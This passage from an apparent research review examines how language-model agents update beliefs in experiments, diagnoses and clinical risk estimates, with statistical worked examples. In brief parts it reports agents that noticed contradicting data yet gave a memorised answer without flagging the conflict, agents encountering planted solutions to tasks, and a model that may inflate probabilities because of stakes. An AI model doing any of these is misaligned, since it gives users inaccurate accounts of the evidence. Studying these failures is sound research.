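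Checking a single comparison repeatedly causes a similar error. When there is no real difference, a 5% significance test gives a false positive 5% of the time, provided the tester looks only once. *The standards of reporting trials in pets (PetSORT)*, a guideline for veterinary research, puts this rate at 23% for five looks, which is 1 − 0.95⁵ and treats the looks as five separate experiments. In a real trial, each look includes the data from the earlier ones, so the false positives overlap and the rate for five evenly spaced looks is about 14%. The rate rises to about 19% for ten looks and 32% for fifty, and a tester who keeps looking indefinitely is certain to get a false positive.

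*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates surveys in which people choose at random, so the options' features have no effect on their choices. The simulated researcher checks the results after 100 respondents and then after every ten more, up to 2,500. Ordinary tests had a false positive rate far above 5%, while tests designed for continuous monitoring stayed below 5%.

Medical researchers face this problem when a treatment looks so good halfway through a trial that it seems wrong to keep withholding it from the comparison group. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarizes a review of 143 trials that investigators stopped early for benefit. On average, these trials had recruited 63% of the planned patients, and half had recorded 66 or fewer outcome events. The median reduction in relative risk was 47%, and trials with fewer events reported larger effects. That pattern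 doesn't prove that stopping early exaggerates effects, because a very effective treatment would also reach a stopping threshold after fewer events. But according to *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, trials stopped early overestimate the relative benefit by about 30% on average.

*Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* explains that trials stopped early tend to overestimate the effect because stopping rules tend to end a trial at a "random high". Suppose a treatment's true effect is 1.5 standard errors at the halfway point, and the investigators will stop if the estimate exceeds 2.5 standard errors. About 16% of such trials will stop, with an average estimate of 3.0, twice the true effect. The trials that continue will have estimates slightly below the truth. Readers who hear mainly about the stopped trials will therefore overestimate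 the effect. Of the 143 trials stopped early, 92 appeared in high-impact medical journals.

### Should the stopping rule change what you believe?

An agent compares a new prompt with an old one on 12 tasks. The new prompt wins nine and loses three. How strong is the evidence that the new prompt is better?

A frequentist statistician needs to know why the agent stopped, because the same results can be significant under one stopping plan but not another. If the agent had planned to run 12 tasks, the probability of at least nine wins by luck is 7.3%, which is above the 5% threshold for significance. If it had planned to continue until the third loss, the probability of lasting at least 12 tasks by luck is 3.3%, which is below the threshold.

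A Bayesian gets the same answer under both plans. If a better prompt would win 75% of the time, each win multiplies the odds that the new prompt is better by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The likelihood ratio for all 12 tasks is

1.5⁹ × 0.5³ = 4.8

This calculation doesn't include the plan. It can leave the plan out as long as the agent decided to stop based only on results it has counted. An agent that discarded a bad batch and started again would break that condition.

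If two prompts are equally good, an agent that keeps testing until the numbers look good will rarely get a favourable likelihood ratio, although frequentists object that anyone can get a favourable result this way. A win and a loss are equally likely, so each test is as likely to multiply the ratio by 1.5 as by 0.5, and the average of the two is 1. The ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays there, so it is a martingale. If it reached 20 in more than 5% of cases, an agent that stopped at 20 would end with an average ratio above 1, which is impossible.

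The remaining disagreement is mostly about priors. The stopped trial's estimate was 3.0 standard errors. If the true effects of comparable treatments vary around zero with a standard deviation of one standard error, the formula for discounting a noisy first figure halves the estimate to 1.5 standard errors. The prior corrects the exaggeration without using the stopping rule. But a Bayesian who considers every effect size equally plausible makes no such correction, and if they check the data often enough, a 95% interval will eventually exclude zero even when the treatment does nothing. Frequentists doubt that researchers know their priors well enough, so they want a guarantee that doesn't depend on one.

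Always-valid tests limit false positives however often anyone checks the results. The simplest version declares a difference once the likelihood ratio reaches 20, which keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) developed such tests for A/B testing, in which companies compare two versions of a web page and tend to watch the results come in. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an Adobe service that uses the same idea to produce intervals that remain valid at every check. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a book on these methods, argues that a ban on checking results early is impossible to enforce, so the statistics should allow for early checks.

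The guarantee makes experiments longer. Five straight wins would satisfy an ordinary one-sided test planned for five tasks, but the always-valid test needs eight. If the new prompt really wins 75% of the time, the ratio takes about 25 tasks on average to reach 20. An agent comparing 20 prompts with the old one would need a ratio of 400 for each to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Even after a valid positive result, the new prompt may still be no better than the old one. If only 5% of new prompts are real improvements, a ratio of 20 raises the probability that this one is an improvement to just 51%.

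### Five models search for better molecules

Statistical safeguards don't help much if an agent overreacts to its results or chooses poor experiments. Akke and colleagues studied both problems by having models search published tables of results for the best candidates. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets: two chemical reactions, two proteins, short peptides, molecules for solar cells and metal catalysts. The datasets ranged from 301 to about 159,000 candidates. Each search began with no results and lasted ten rounds, with three to ten experiments per round. The researchers repeated every condition 15 times.

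The experiments also varied how much the models could use prior knowledge. One version of the task gave the real names of the ingredients and, for most datasets, their chemical properties. Another replaced most names with generic labels but kept the properties. The third removed the chemistry and presented the search as a puzzle about combinations of unrelated things. All three versions used the same underlying results.

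The researchers inferred each model's beliefs in two ways. They had GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimate the probability the model gave to each ingredient being in the best candidate. They also looked at which experiments the model chose. If four of a model's five proposals use the same solvent, the model probably rates that solvent highly. The two measures correlated at 0.76 across 13,484 reasoning traces from six datasets. The catalyst dataset was too hard to score this way.

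All five models overreacted. Even after correction for measurement noise, their beliefs showed excess movement and negative martingale slopes at every step and with all three levels of prior information. Beliefs moved about three times as far at the first update as at later ones. The first results often contain the most new information, so a large first update isn't a mistake in itself.

Neither measure of belief is ideal. An agent chooses experiments partly to learn, so it may change all five proposals without changing its mind much. Some of the reasoning shown to GPT-5-mini also included the final choices, although in 35% of batches the agent didn't select an ingredient that GPT-5-mini had rated highest.

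Badly calibrated starting beliefs could also produce some of the apparent overreaction. Akke and colleagues take the beliefs' Brier scores of about 0.30 as a sign of overconfidence, but the scoring makes that hard to judge. The probabilities for all the ingredients of one type had to add up to 1, even though a third of the ingredients counted as good. With 12 ingredients, an agent with no opinion would give each a probability of 1/12 and score 0.285. The puzzle version is better evidence, because models still overreacted there, despite having no chemical knowledge to be overconfident about.

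Prior knowledge helped, on average, about as much as one extra batch of experiments, but the margin of error included zero. With full information, the models beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell molecules and the peptides, but no configuration beat it on average across the datasets.

In one reaction, prior knowledge led GPT-5.4 to a worse choice of ligand, a molecule that helps the catalyst work. The best ligand was the obscure CgMe-PPh, but X-Phos is much better known and a common choice for that type of reaction. When GPT-5.4 saw the real names, it used X-Phos in 63% of its experiments and CgMe-PPh in 6%. In the puzzle version, it used X-Phos in 12% and CgMe-PPh in 49%. A model can therefore overreact to the results it sees and still miss the best option, because its prior knowledge influences which experiments it runs.

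### Staying close to earlier experiments

The models also explored much less than their reasoning traces suggested. The researchers found that 92% of the traces mentioned exploration, and the models usually tried something they had described as exploratory. But a stated intention to explore had almost no correlation with how much the next experiments differed from earlier ones. Reasoning models stayed closer to previous candidates than any of the statistical methods except one that changes a single ingredient of the best candidate so far. Akke and colleagues call this "context-stickiness".

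Instructing the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty made them slightly less likely to avoid uncertain candidates but had no significant effect on the other measures of exploration, including how new the chosen candidates were. Giving the models a tool that estimated each candidate's value and uncertainty helped more, though they still explored less than the tool's own exploratory strategies.

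To find the cause, the researchers removed the list of earlier results from the prompt. The agent could then use those results only through the tool, which fitted a statistical model to them and ranked the untested candidates. Without the list, the agent chose uncertain candidates about as readily as Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks candidates in proportion to their chance of being the best. Its choices also better matched its stated intention to explore.

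In that comparison, the researchers had also turned off a filter that let the agent exclude candidates from the tool's ranking. They then tested the two changes separately on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. With full information, turning off the filter alone made almost no difference to how new the agent's choices were. Removing the list alone made them somewhat newer, raising the score from about −0.30 to about −0.25 on a scale where random choice scores zero.

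The test shows that the list of results causes agents to stay close to earlier candidates, but not that it makes them overreact in what they believe, which is a separate claim. Part of the change in behavior when the list was removed may come from the tool, since an agent with no list has little else to rely on and will do whatever exploration the tool recommends. Removing the list also didn't clearly improve performance. On some datasets, small changes to a good candidate work well, so staying close can be the right strategy.

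### Do agents use the results at all?

In an earlier study, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) reached a very different conclusion, that the agents they tested ignored experimental feedback. The agents looked for genes that affect a cell when switched off. Each agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, from a list of more than 18,000. In a second condition, the researchers shuffled the results so that they no longer belonged to the right genes. Across five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average total of 265 relevant genes with the true results and 270 with the shuffled ones. Two small open models also did about as well with shuffled results.

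Akke and colleagues suggest that the agents may have used the feedback but stayed near the genes already listed in the prompt, and shuffling the results didn't change that list. This is possible, but it explains only part of the finding. An agent that overreacts to results should do worse when the results are false, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't.

A better explanation is that the models were too weak. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, ran a similar search of about 8,000 genes, with ten rounds of 100 choices:

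| Feedback | Relevant genes found by Sonnet 4.5 | By Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| Shuffled results | Not tested | 18.4 |

Random choice found 11. True results barely helped Sonnet 4.5 but helped Sonnet 4.6 a lot. Shuffled results didn't significantly change the average, but on the three hardest targets they cut Sonnet 4.6's discoveries by 26% to 41% compared with no feedback, as it pursued gene families that had only seemed promising. This shows that the agent used the feedback, but not that it overreacted, because the shuffled results would have misled any agent that trusted them.

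Sonnet 4.5 may have learned more than its score reflects. When it had feedback, 45% of the genes it proposed were not on the list of available genes, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. The program replaced these unavailable genes with random ones. The prompt also helped both models by listing the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes, since related genes often have similar names.

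In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) hid the results instead of shuffling them. Every language model they tested then found fewer relevant genes, so all of them had been using the feedback. But feedback helped a specialized model much more, because that model had learned from 1,349 past experiments how to use results to make the next choice. The best system used a language model for the first three rounds, when general knowledge mattered most, and the specialized model for the other seven.

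Claims that agents ignore experimental results are therefore out of date for capable models. Agents can still use results badly, by changing their beliefs too much or by learning too little about where to search next.

### Prior knowledge against new data

He and colleagues found entrenchment in models that reasoned without new evidence. Akke and colleagues propose that models entrench when they have rich prior knowledge and no data, and overreact when they have weak data and little prior knowledge. Scientific experiments combine rich prior knowledge with weak data, and in that setting the models overreacted.

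Their own experiment supports only part of this explanation. When they varied prior knowledge from full chemical information to almost none, the overreaction hardly changed, which suggests that the presence of data matters more than the amount of prior knowledge. But they never tested the same models without data or with very strong data.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used a different measure and found overreaction in newer models as well. They showed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol up to 16 published results about a biological hypothesis, such as whether a drug increases a gene's activity in a certain cell line. They then checked whether the hypotheses to which the models had assigned a higher probability after seeing results were true more often. Suppose a model quadruples its odds after a result, but such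 results only double the odds that the hypothesis is true. The model has then moved twice as far as it should on the log scale, which gives a slope of 0.5.

The slopes showed that the models overreacted. Because the comparison groups cases with similar starting beliefs, a poor prior can't explain this as easily as it could in the study by Akke and colleagues. However, random variation in the models' answers would also lower the slope. The order of the results also affected the answers, which shouldn't happen. The models were picking up real information from the evidence but turning it into poor probabilities. Both ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three-quarters of the time, yet their Brier scores were no better than the score from answering 50% every time.

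Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, found the opposite error when a model had already learned the textbook answer. They gave agents files of measurements from single cells, then altered the files so that the data supported a different answer. On ten questions about genes, the agents followed the altered data in 58% of runs. This rose to 93% when Zhang and Li hid the gene names, so the agents could evidently analyse the data but often relied on memory instead. They often noticed the change and still gave the original answer. That may sometimes be reasonable, because a file that contradicts well-established biology could be faulty, but an agent that suspects a fault should report the conflict.

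These findings suggest a more specific version of the proposal, in which the important factor may be whether a model starts with a particular answer, rather than how much knowledge it has of the subject. In the searches by Akke and colleagues, the models had some knowledge of chemistry but apparently not of the best candidates, and the researchers had excluded the one dataset whose answers the models seemed to have memorised. The agents in Zhang and Li's tests could answer most of the questions without opening the data. GPT-5.4's preference for one specific answer, X-Phos, also fits. This is still a guess, because the studies used different models and measured different things.

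It also leaves out cases in which agents ignore information they had no reason to expect. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the agents' working environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, over 90% of attempts included documentation for a command that would return the full solution, but fewer than 7% used the command. Some agents may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating. If that isn't the main reason, agents may react strongly to results they asked for and hardly at all to useful information they didn't ask for.

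A good test would vary prior knowledge and data separately. Each agent would see the same experiment with real or invented names, and with no data, a weak result or a strong one. In the version with real names, half of the cases should be ones where the model already gives a specific answer with confidence. If prior knowledge and data together determine which error an agent makes, the same agent should switch from entrenchment to overreaction when invented names replace the real ones and it sees a weak result. If the error depends on remembering a specific answer, general knowledge of the subject should make little difference.

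### Early rewards and options that agents abandon

The simplest experiments on exploration are bandit tasks, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, and must balance using the option that looks best against learning more about the others. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes studies from 2024 and early 2025 in which language models tended to explore too little and settle on options that had already given rewards. Those studies used much older models, but later work has found a similar problem.

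In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegates each of 50 consecutive tasks to one of two other agents, one of which is better. A good strategy tries both and then mostly uses the better one. Across 30 runs, the language-model agents tended to choose one partner within the first few tasks and use it almost every time. In many runs, they chose the worse partner and never reconsidered.

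Such an early choice is often wrong because the sample is tiny. Suppose one partner succeeds on 70% of tasks and the other on 50%. An agent that tries each once, picks the one that did better and breaks ties at random will choose the worse partner 40% of the time. After ten tries each, the risk is about 18%. An agent that abandons the better partner gets no further results from that partner, so it never finds out that the partner's first failure was bad luck.

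Overreaction can look like entrenchment. The agent makes too much of the first result, then appears stubborn because it has stopped collecting evidence that could change its mind. A tester who looked only at the last 40 rounds would mistake this overreaction for entrenchment. To tell the difference, the tester can give the agent a few results from the abandoned option. If those results are good, an agent that had overreacted should return to that option, while an entrenched agent would stay where it was.

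Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found in *Semantic Bandits* that the names of the options affected which ones models explored. Models also explored substantially more when rewards were negative than when they were equivalent but positive. An agent that scores its experiments by errors may therefore search more widely than one that scores the same experiments by successes, even though the best option is the same either way.

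## First explanations that persist

Agents that diagnose faults can settle on an explanation as hastily as the delegating agents settled on a partner. An agent that blames a new release for an outage may spend the whole investigation reading the release's code and never check the disk that failed.

### Anchoring, premature commitment and strong priors

Anchoring means that an agent's later beliefs stay too close to a number, hint or explanation it met early. Premature commitment means settling on one explanation early and no longer seeking or using evidence for others. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. An anchored agent may read every log and still move its estimate too little, while a prematurely committed agent may weigh each log it reads correctly but read only those about the cause it has settled on.

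An agent can also have good reason to keep its first explanation. Suppose faulty releases cause 95% of a service's outages, and a check then gives a result that is four times as likely if the release is not at fault. The odds that the release is at fault fall from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, a probability of 83%, so the agent is right to keep blaming it. An agent that lowered its estimate only to 92% would be anchored, with a reaction coefficient of 0.36. Both agents name the same cause, so their diagnoses don't show which of them weighed the evidence correctly. An agent can also be right to end its search early if no remaining check could push the probability across the action threshold.

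### The order test

The same independent evidence should lead to the same belief regardless of the order in which it arrives, because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios. A tester can check whether order affects an agent's belief without knowing any of the ratios.

The test also works when pieces of evidence overlap, since an alert and its copy are worth the same together whichever arrives first.

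A final belief that leans towards the first reports shows anchoring, and one that leans towards the last reports shows that the agent gives recent evidence too much weight. An agent can pass the test and still be wrong, because one that moved a third as far as it should on every report would reach the same wrong answer whatever order the reports came in.

The exception is evidence whose timing matters. If database errors began at 12:15 and the release went out at 12:20, the release did not cause the first errors. A patient whose oxygen level fell and then recovered is in a different state from one whose level rose and then fell. The tester should shuffle the order of the reports but leave the times written on them. It also helps to tell the agent that the order is random, because a colleague who forwards one log first may be hinting that it matters most.

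*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* applies the test to criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Models received the evidence over three rounds, starting with the items that most favoured either the prosecution or the defence. The paper reports "partial invariance" to the order, so the order still had some effect.

Order can matter much more when an agent has to find the evidence itself. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), the first page of search results always listed the same documents, some supporting the right answer, some a wrong answer and some neither. Only the order of the documents supporting the right and wrong answers changed. Nine of the ten models adopted an answer more often when its supporting documents came first, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. For the tenth, Claude Fable, too many responses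 were missing to tell. When the models instead received all the documents in full at the start, nine of the ten showed no detectable effect of order.

The results for Claude Opus 5 suggest why. In the 58 trials where it saw the wrong side first but also opened the document supporting the right answer, it never adopted the wrong answer. When it didn't open that document, it adopted the wrong answer 43% of the time. Opus chose which documents to open, so the trials may have differed in other ways. The search condition was also harder because the agent started with less text. Still, this looks more like premature commitment than anchoring. The first result affected what the agent read, but the agent judged the evidence well once it had read both sides.

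### Wrong causes in cloud outages

A fault in one part of a cloud service often sets off alerts in several others, so the first plausible cause is often wrong. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses of 300 faults in two test systems, using six open models with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters. Each model ranked three possible causes. In some runs it received all the alerts and a full map of the system at once, and in others it used tools to look up components step by step. The best model, Qwen 3 32B, included the right cause among its three in at most 36% of cases on the simpler system and 9% on the harder one.

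The researchers read 170 runs and listed 16 kinds of reasoning failure, from invented evidence to arithmetic mistakes. They mark a run for anchoring if the agent fixes on one hypothesis early and explores fewer than two reasonable alternatives. They use a separate category, failure to update belief, for an agent that keeps a claim after a tool has contradicted it. In their example, an agent blames a cache for discarding data, sees a report that the cache is working normally, and still blames it in the final answer. Failure to update belief is closer to anchoring in the strict sense than their anchoring category, which mostly covers premature commitment.

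GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 of the runs. The average run contained about five of the 16 failures. Anchoring was more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models, especially in runs with many steps.

Both failures were among the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis. Runs with either failure were less likely to be correct, by at least 15 percentage points and at least 45% in relative terms. For example, success rates of 34% without the failure and 18% with it would meet both thresholds.

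This correlation doesn't show how many diagnoses an agent would get right if it stopped anchoring, because a confusing fault can cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer. GPT-5's instructions for marking failures also mention the correct answer as context and warn against marking a failure merely because the agent got the answer wrong. If GPT-5 could see the correct answer, it may still have been more likely to mark anchoring in a wrong diagnosis than in a right one. Some of the other correlations clearly can't be causal. For example, runs in which an agent blamed a component that had only reported a symptom were more often correct, because a run counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right and as flawed if any contained the error.

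Riddell and colleagues also ran something close to an order test, listing the same alerts either by time or by component. The choice seldom made a significant difference to accuracy. That fits the search experiment, since here too the models had all the alerts from the start. However, average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change.

Prominent alerts may have influenced the models more than early ones. Alerts that recorded calls between services were noisy and plentiful. Models concentrated on those calls and neglected other connections, such as which services shared a machine. Removing these alerts often improved the diagnoses, by up to 6 or 7 percentage points.

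### When repeated runs settle

Operators want to know, before an agent acts, whether it has settled on an explanation. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for a sign of this in a model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word. They had Llama 3.1 70B research 100 questions ten times each and compared the hidden states of the ten runs at the same step. They treated similar states as a sign that the runs had converged.

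Runs whose states were more alike at the fourth step tended to behave more consistently afterwards. The correlation between similarity and variation in run length was −0.35. The same pattern appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions.

The simplest explanation is that the runs had retrieved similar text. The similarity of that text predicted consistency better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states did not significantly improve the prediction. The link was also absent on the harder half of the questions, where a warning would be most useful.

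Convergence also did not indicate whether the answer was right. The average similarity was 0.90 for questions the model usually got right and 0.93 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. The model got 23 of the 100 questions wrong in all ten runs, so taking the majority answer across runs would not have corrected those.

Mehta and Datta say they did not directly observe a run in which an agent met contrary evidence and failed to use it, so their experiment does not show agents committing too soon, despite the paper's title. They also told some agents to commit to a strategy after the third step. This made the runs more uniform than adding neutral text of the same length, but accuracy was about the same (91% and 90%), and the standard agent scored 92%. Settling early is therefore not always harmful, and it saves time when the agent settles on the right explanation.

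### Keeping the reporter's theory apart

The first explanation often comes from the person who reports the problem. In early trials at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which operates driverless mining trucks, a single agent fixated on causes suggested in the ticket. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates the reporter's theory from the symptoms. The system rewrites the ticket in neutral terms, and several analysts, each a separate session of the same model, investigate from that version. Only one extra analyst receives the reporter's theory, and it must look for evidence for and against it.

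In tests on 12 past incidents, using the code as it stood before each fix, the system included the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model (Claude Sonnet 5) and tools. Its median cost per incident was $8.69, about nine times the single agent's $0.94.

In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp representing a drop it was forbidden to enter, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the ramp. Exceeding a certain speed had switched off the truck's search for ground it couldn't drive on. The reporter, who had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit, blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's theory. An analyst that knew about the speeding but not the theory found the real cause.

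In another case, deleting the reporter's theory altogether would have been a mistake, because only the analyst that received it produced a hypothesis that both human experts gave full marks. A reporter's theory is evidence, and an experienced operator's may be strong evidence. The system weighs the theory against other explanations without letting it shape all of them.

Only six of the 12 tickets contained a theory, and the two systems also differed in budget and method, so the extra two successes can't be attributed to hiding the theory. A cheaper experiment would run the single agent twice, once with the theory in the ticket and once without. The ranking also favours hypotheses that several analysts reach, which is a weakness because the analysts share a model and a summary of the evidence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In the ramp case, the correct hypothesis ranked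 third because only one analyst had found it.

A question can also presuppose an explanation. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for agents that investigate security incidents. The researchers found that many of the training questions they had collected gave away part of the answer. One asked which address was responsible for the port scan (a search for openings in a network), which assumed that a scan had happened. They changed it to ask first whether there was any evidence of a scan.

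These diagnoses were all made after the event. In a live system, a wrong first explanation can also lead to a wrong repair. The database agent, for example, shipped fixes based on explanations it later withdrew.

### A patient's earlier risk score

Doctors also revise their judgments as results come in, and some agents do this badly. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that kept an infection as its main diagnosis through three rounds of information and never identified the patient's relapsed bone marrow disease. In another case, a model saw from the medication list that a patient's immune system was weak, assumed HIV, and missed the more likely explanation, a relapsed lymphoma. Evaluators selected these examples, so they don't show how common the failure is.

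Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, measured the effect in records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. Half of the patients later went on a ventilator, and the other half were similar but did not. At up to four points in the first day, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the patient's data alone and once with its own previous assessment added.

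The previous assessment hurt later estimates more often than it helped them. For the main model, Qwen3-8B, it made 46% of them less accurate and 30% more accurate. All eight models tested, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, had the same problem to some degree.

Sticking to old estimates may not be the whole reason, because adding the previous assessment also raised Qwen's estimates by 9.5 points on average. At most half of the estimates were followed by ventilation within 24 hours, so anything that generally raises estimates will worsen more of them than it improves.

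A second experiment isolates the influence of the earlier estimate. Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and told Qwen that its previous estimate had been 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Changing that figure from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. In a similar experiment on drugs that raise blood pressure, the increase was 24 points.

The 26-point shift was too large. Qwen's earlier estimate came from measurements that the current summary, which covered the previous 24 hours, mostly still included. Adjusting for the estimate would count most of that evidence twice, so the correct shift was close to zero. If the earlier number had been a true base rate, the correct shift could have been far larger. With no other evidence, base rates of 10% and 90% give answers of 10% and 90%, which are 80 points apart. That difference would shrink to 26 points only if the patient's data had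 a likelihood ratio of about 25 in one direction.

The paper also reports that a misleading earlier number raised the average error by 26 points compared with a helpful one. This is the same result in another form, because moving an estimate 26 points away from the outcome adds 26 points of error.

Telling the model to resist the earlier number hardly helped. One prompt told it to assess the current evidence first, and another warned that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date. Each reduced the earlier number's effect by less than 1.5 points. Neither made the estimates more accurate, and the warning made them slightly worse. Zeng and Zhang then tried a rule that accepted a change caused by the earlier assessment only if the patient's breathing measurements had clearly moved in the same direction. The accepted changes did more good than harm, but the rule accepted the revised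 estimate in fewer than 6% of cases, and even then it was no more accurate on average than an estimate made from scratch.

Leaving out the earlier estimate solves the problem here because the summary repeats nearly all the evidence behind it. It would be a bad rule for the forecasting agents that drifted when they couldn't keep notes, since they could no longer see the articles they had read weeks before. An agent's notes should therefore record the evidence and its source, so that a later estimate can start from the evidence rather than the old number.

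The controlled tests used only Qwen3-8B, whose Brier score of 0.28 was worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always answering 50%. A stronger model might rely less on the earlier number because it could learn more from the measurements.

### Bad news and good news

Zeng and Zhang also kept the previous assessment fixed and changed the breathing measurements for the better or the worse, by matched amounts:

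| Size of the change | Effect of worsening, in points | Effect of improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16 | −12 |
| Moderate | +31 | −19 |
| Strong | +45 | −26 |

Qwen nearly always moved its estimate in the right direction, and moved it further for larger changes. Repeating old measurements left the estimate unchanged 97% of the time, so Qwen wasn't reacting to just any new text. But it reacted more to bad news than to good.

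Part of the gap is arithmetic, because an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. The gap then reversed slightly for subtle changes but remained for moderate and strong ones.

This correction has its own bias. Suppose an agent starts at 30% and correctly applies a likelihood ratio of 4 in each direction. Bad news raises its estimate to 63%, which is 47% of the distance to 100%. Good news lowers it to 10%, which is 68% of the distance to 0%. An agent that updates correctly would therefore seem to favour good news at low starting estimates and bad news at high ones. Qwen's bias towards bad news was largest among the patients with the lowest starting estimates, where the correction favours good news, so the correction is unlikely to have created the bias there. Comparing changes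 in log-odds would avoid the problem.

The model's larger response to bad news was correct if the worsening signs were stronger evidence than the improving ones. Oxygen saturation, for example, can fall a long way from 95% but can rise by only 5 points, and a sharp fall may predict the next day much better than a rise does. The researchers matched the changes by size, not by likelihood ratio, so nobody knows how much larger the response to bad news should have been.

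If they weren't, the gap is a bias, and it can build up. Suppose an agent gives bad news its full weight but good news only 0.6 of its proper weight, and it starts by putting a patient's risk at 30%. After five bad signs and five equally strong good ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, the estimate should still be 30%, but the agent's would be 87%. The agent would look anchored on an early alarm, when in fact it underweights signs of recovery.

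The bias could also come from a model raising its probability estimate because missing a patient who is about to stop breathing is much worse than preparing a ventilator that nobody needs. That is a good reason to act on a low risk, but it doesn't make the risk higher. If a hospital has already chosen to act at 10% because a miss is so serious, and the model reports a true 4% risk as 12% for the same reason, the hospital counts the seriousness of a miss twice and treats patients it meant to leave alone.

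A tester can check for this by changing the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. One version of the prompt could say that the estimate will decide whether staff prepare a ventilator, and another could say that it is for a study of old records. The probability should be the same in both. If the bias towards bad news shrinks in the second version, the agent has let the consequences of an error affect its estimate. If the bias doesn't change, the tester needs to find the true likelihood ratios by counting how often similar improvements and declines came before ventilation in past records.

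### Sticking to an answer and giving in to criticism

Language models can also seem far too willing to change their answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both faults in the same models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, told it another model's answer and accuracy, and then asked for a final choice. That other model didn't exist, so the researchers could set both. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

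Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. It changed its answer in 13% of cases when it could see its first answer, compared with 33% when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, those rates rose to 39% with the first answer visible and 85% with it hidden. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 points, even when the adviser's answer was hidden and the model had no new information.

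Yet it also reacted too strongly to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warranted. Supporting advice raised its confidence by about the right amount, 1.1 times the correct change. These ratios compare changes in percentage points, so they are not reaction coefficients.

The points at which the model gave way show the same thing more directly. An ideal agent should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma gave way at much higher levels of confidence:

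| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal agent switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a question with two options is no better than a coin flip, but Gemma treated disagreement from such an adviser as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3. For the other two advisers, the implied ratios were about 12 and 24, when the correct ones are 1.5 and 2.3. On the log scale, Gemma exaggerated more for the weaker of these two, as people also do when they judge weak signals.

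Both faults can be present because they affect confidence separately. Seeing its own answer raises the model's confidence by a fixed amount, and opposing advice then lowers it too much. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall 17 points, to 63%. When the first answer is hidden, confidence falls 2.58 times as far, to about 37%, and the model switches. When the answer is visible, Kumaran and colleagues estimate that the advice counts for twice what it should, a fall of 34 points, but seeing the answer adds 21. The model ends up about 67% confident and keeps its answer.

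That is only 4 points from the correct figure because two large errors nearly cancel out, so removing just one of them could make the model worse. The averages show the same cancellation. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence was 30 points too low with its answer hidden but only 9 points too high with its answer visible. A tester who looked only at cases with the answer visible would think the model weighed advice fairly well.

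The boost depends on the model treating the answer as its own. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model, Gemma changed its answer about as often as when it saw no answer at all (33% compared with 31%). Nor was Gemma simply copying the visible answer, since it corrected about three-quarters of the wrong answers that the researchers substituted for its own in an easy test of which number was even.

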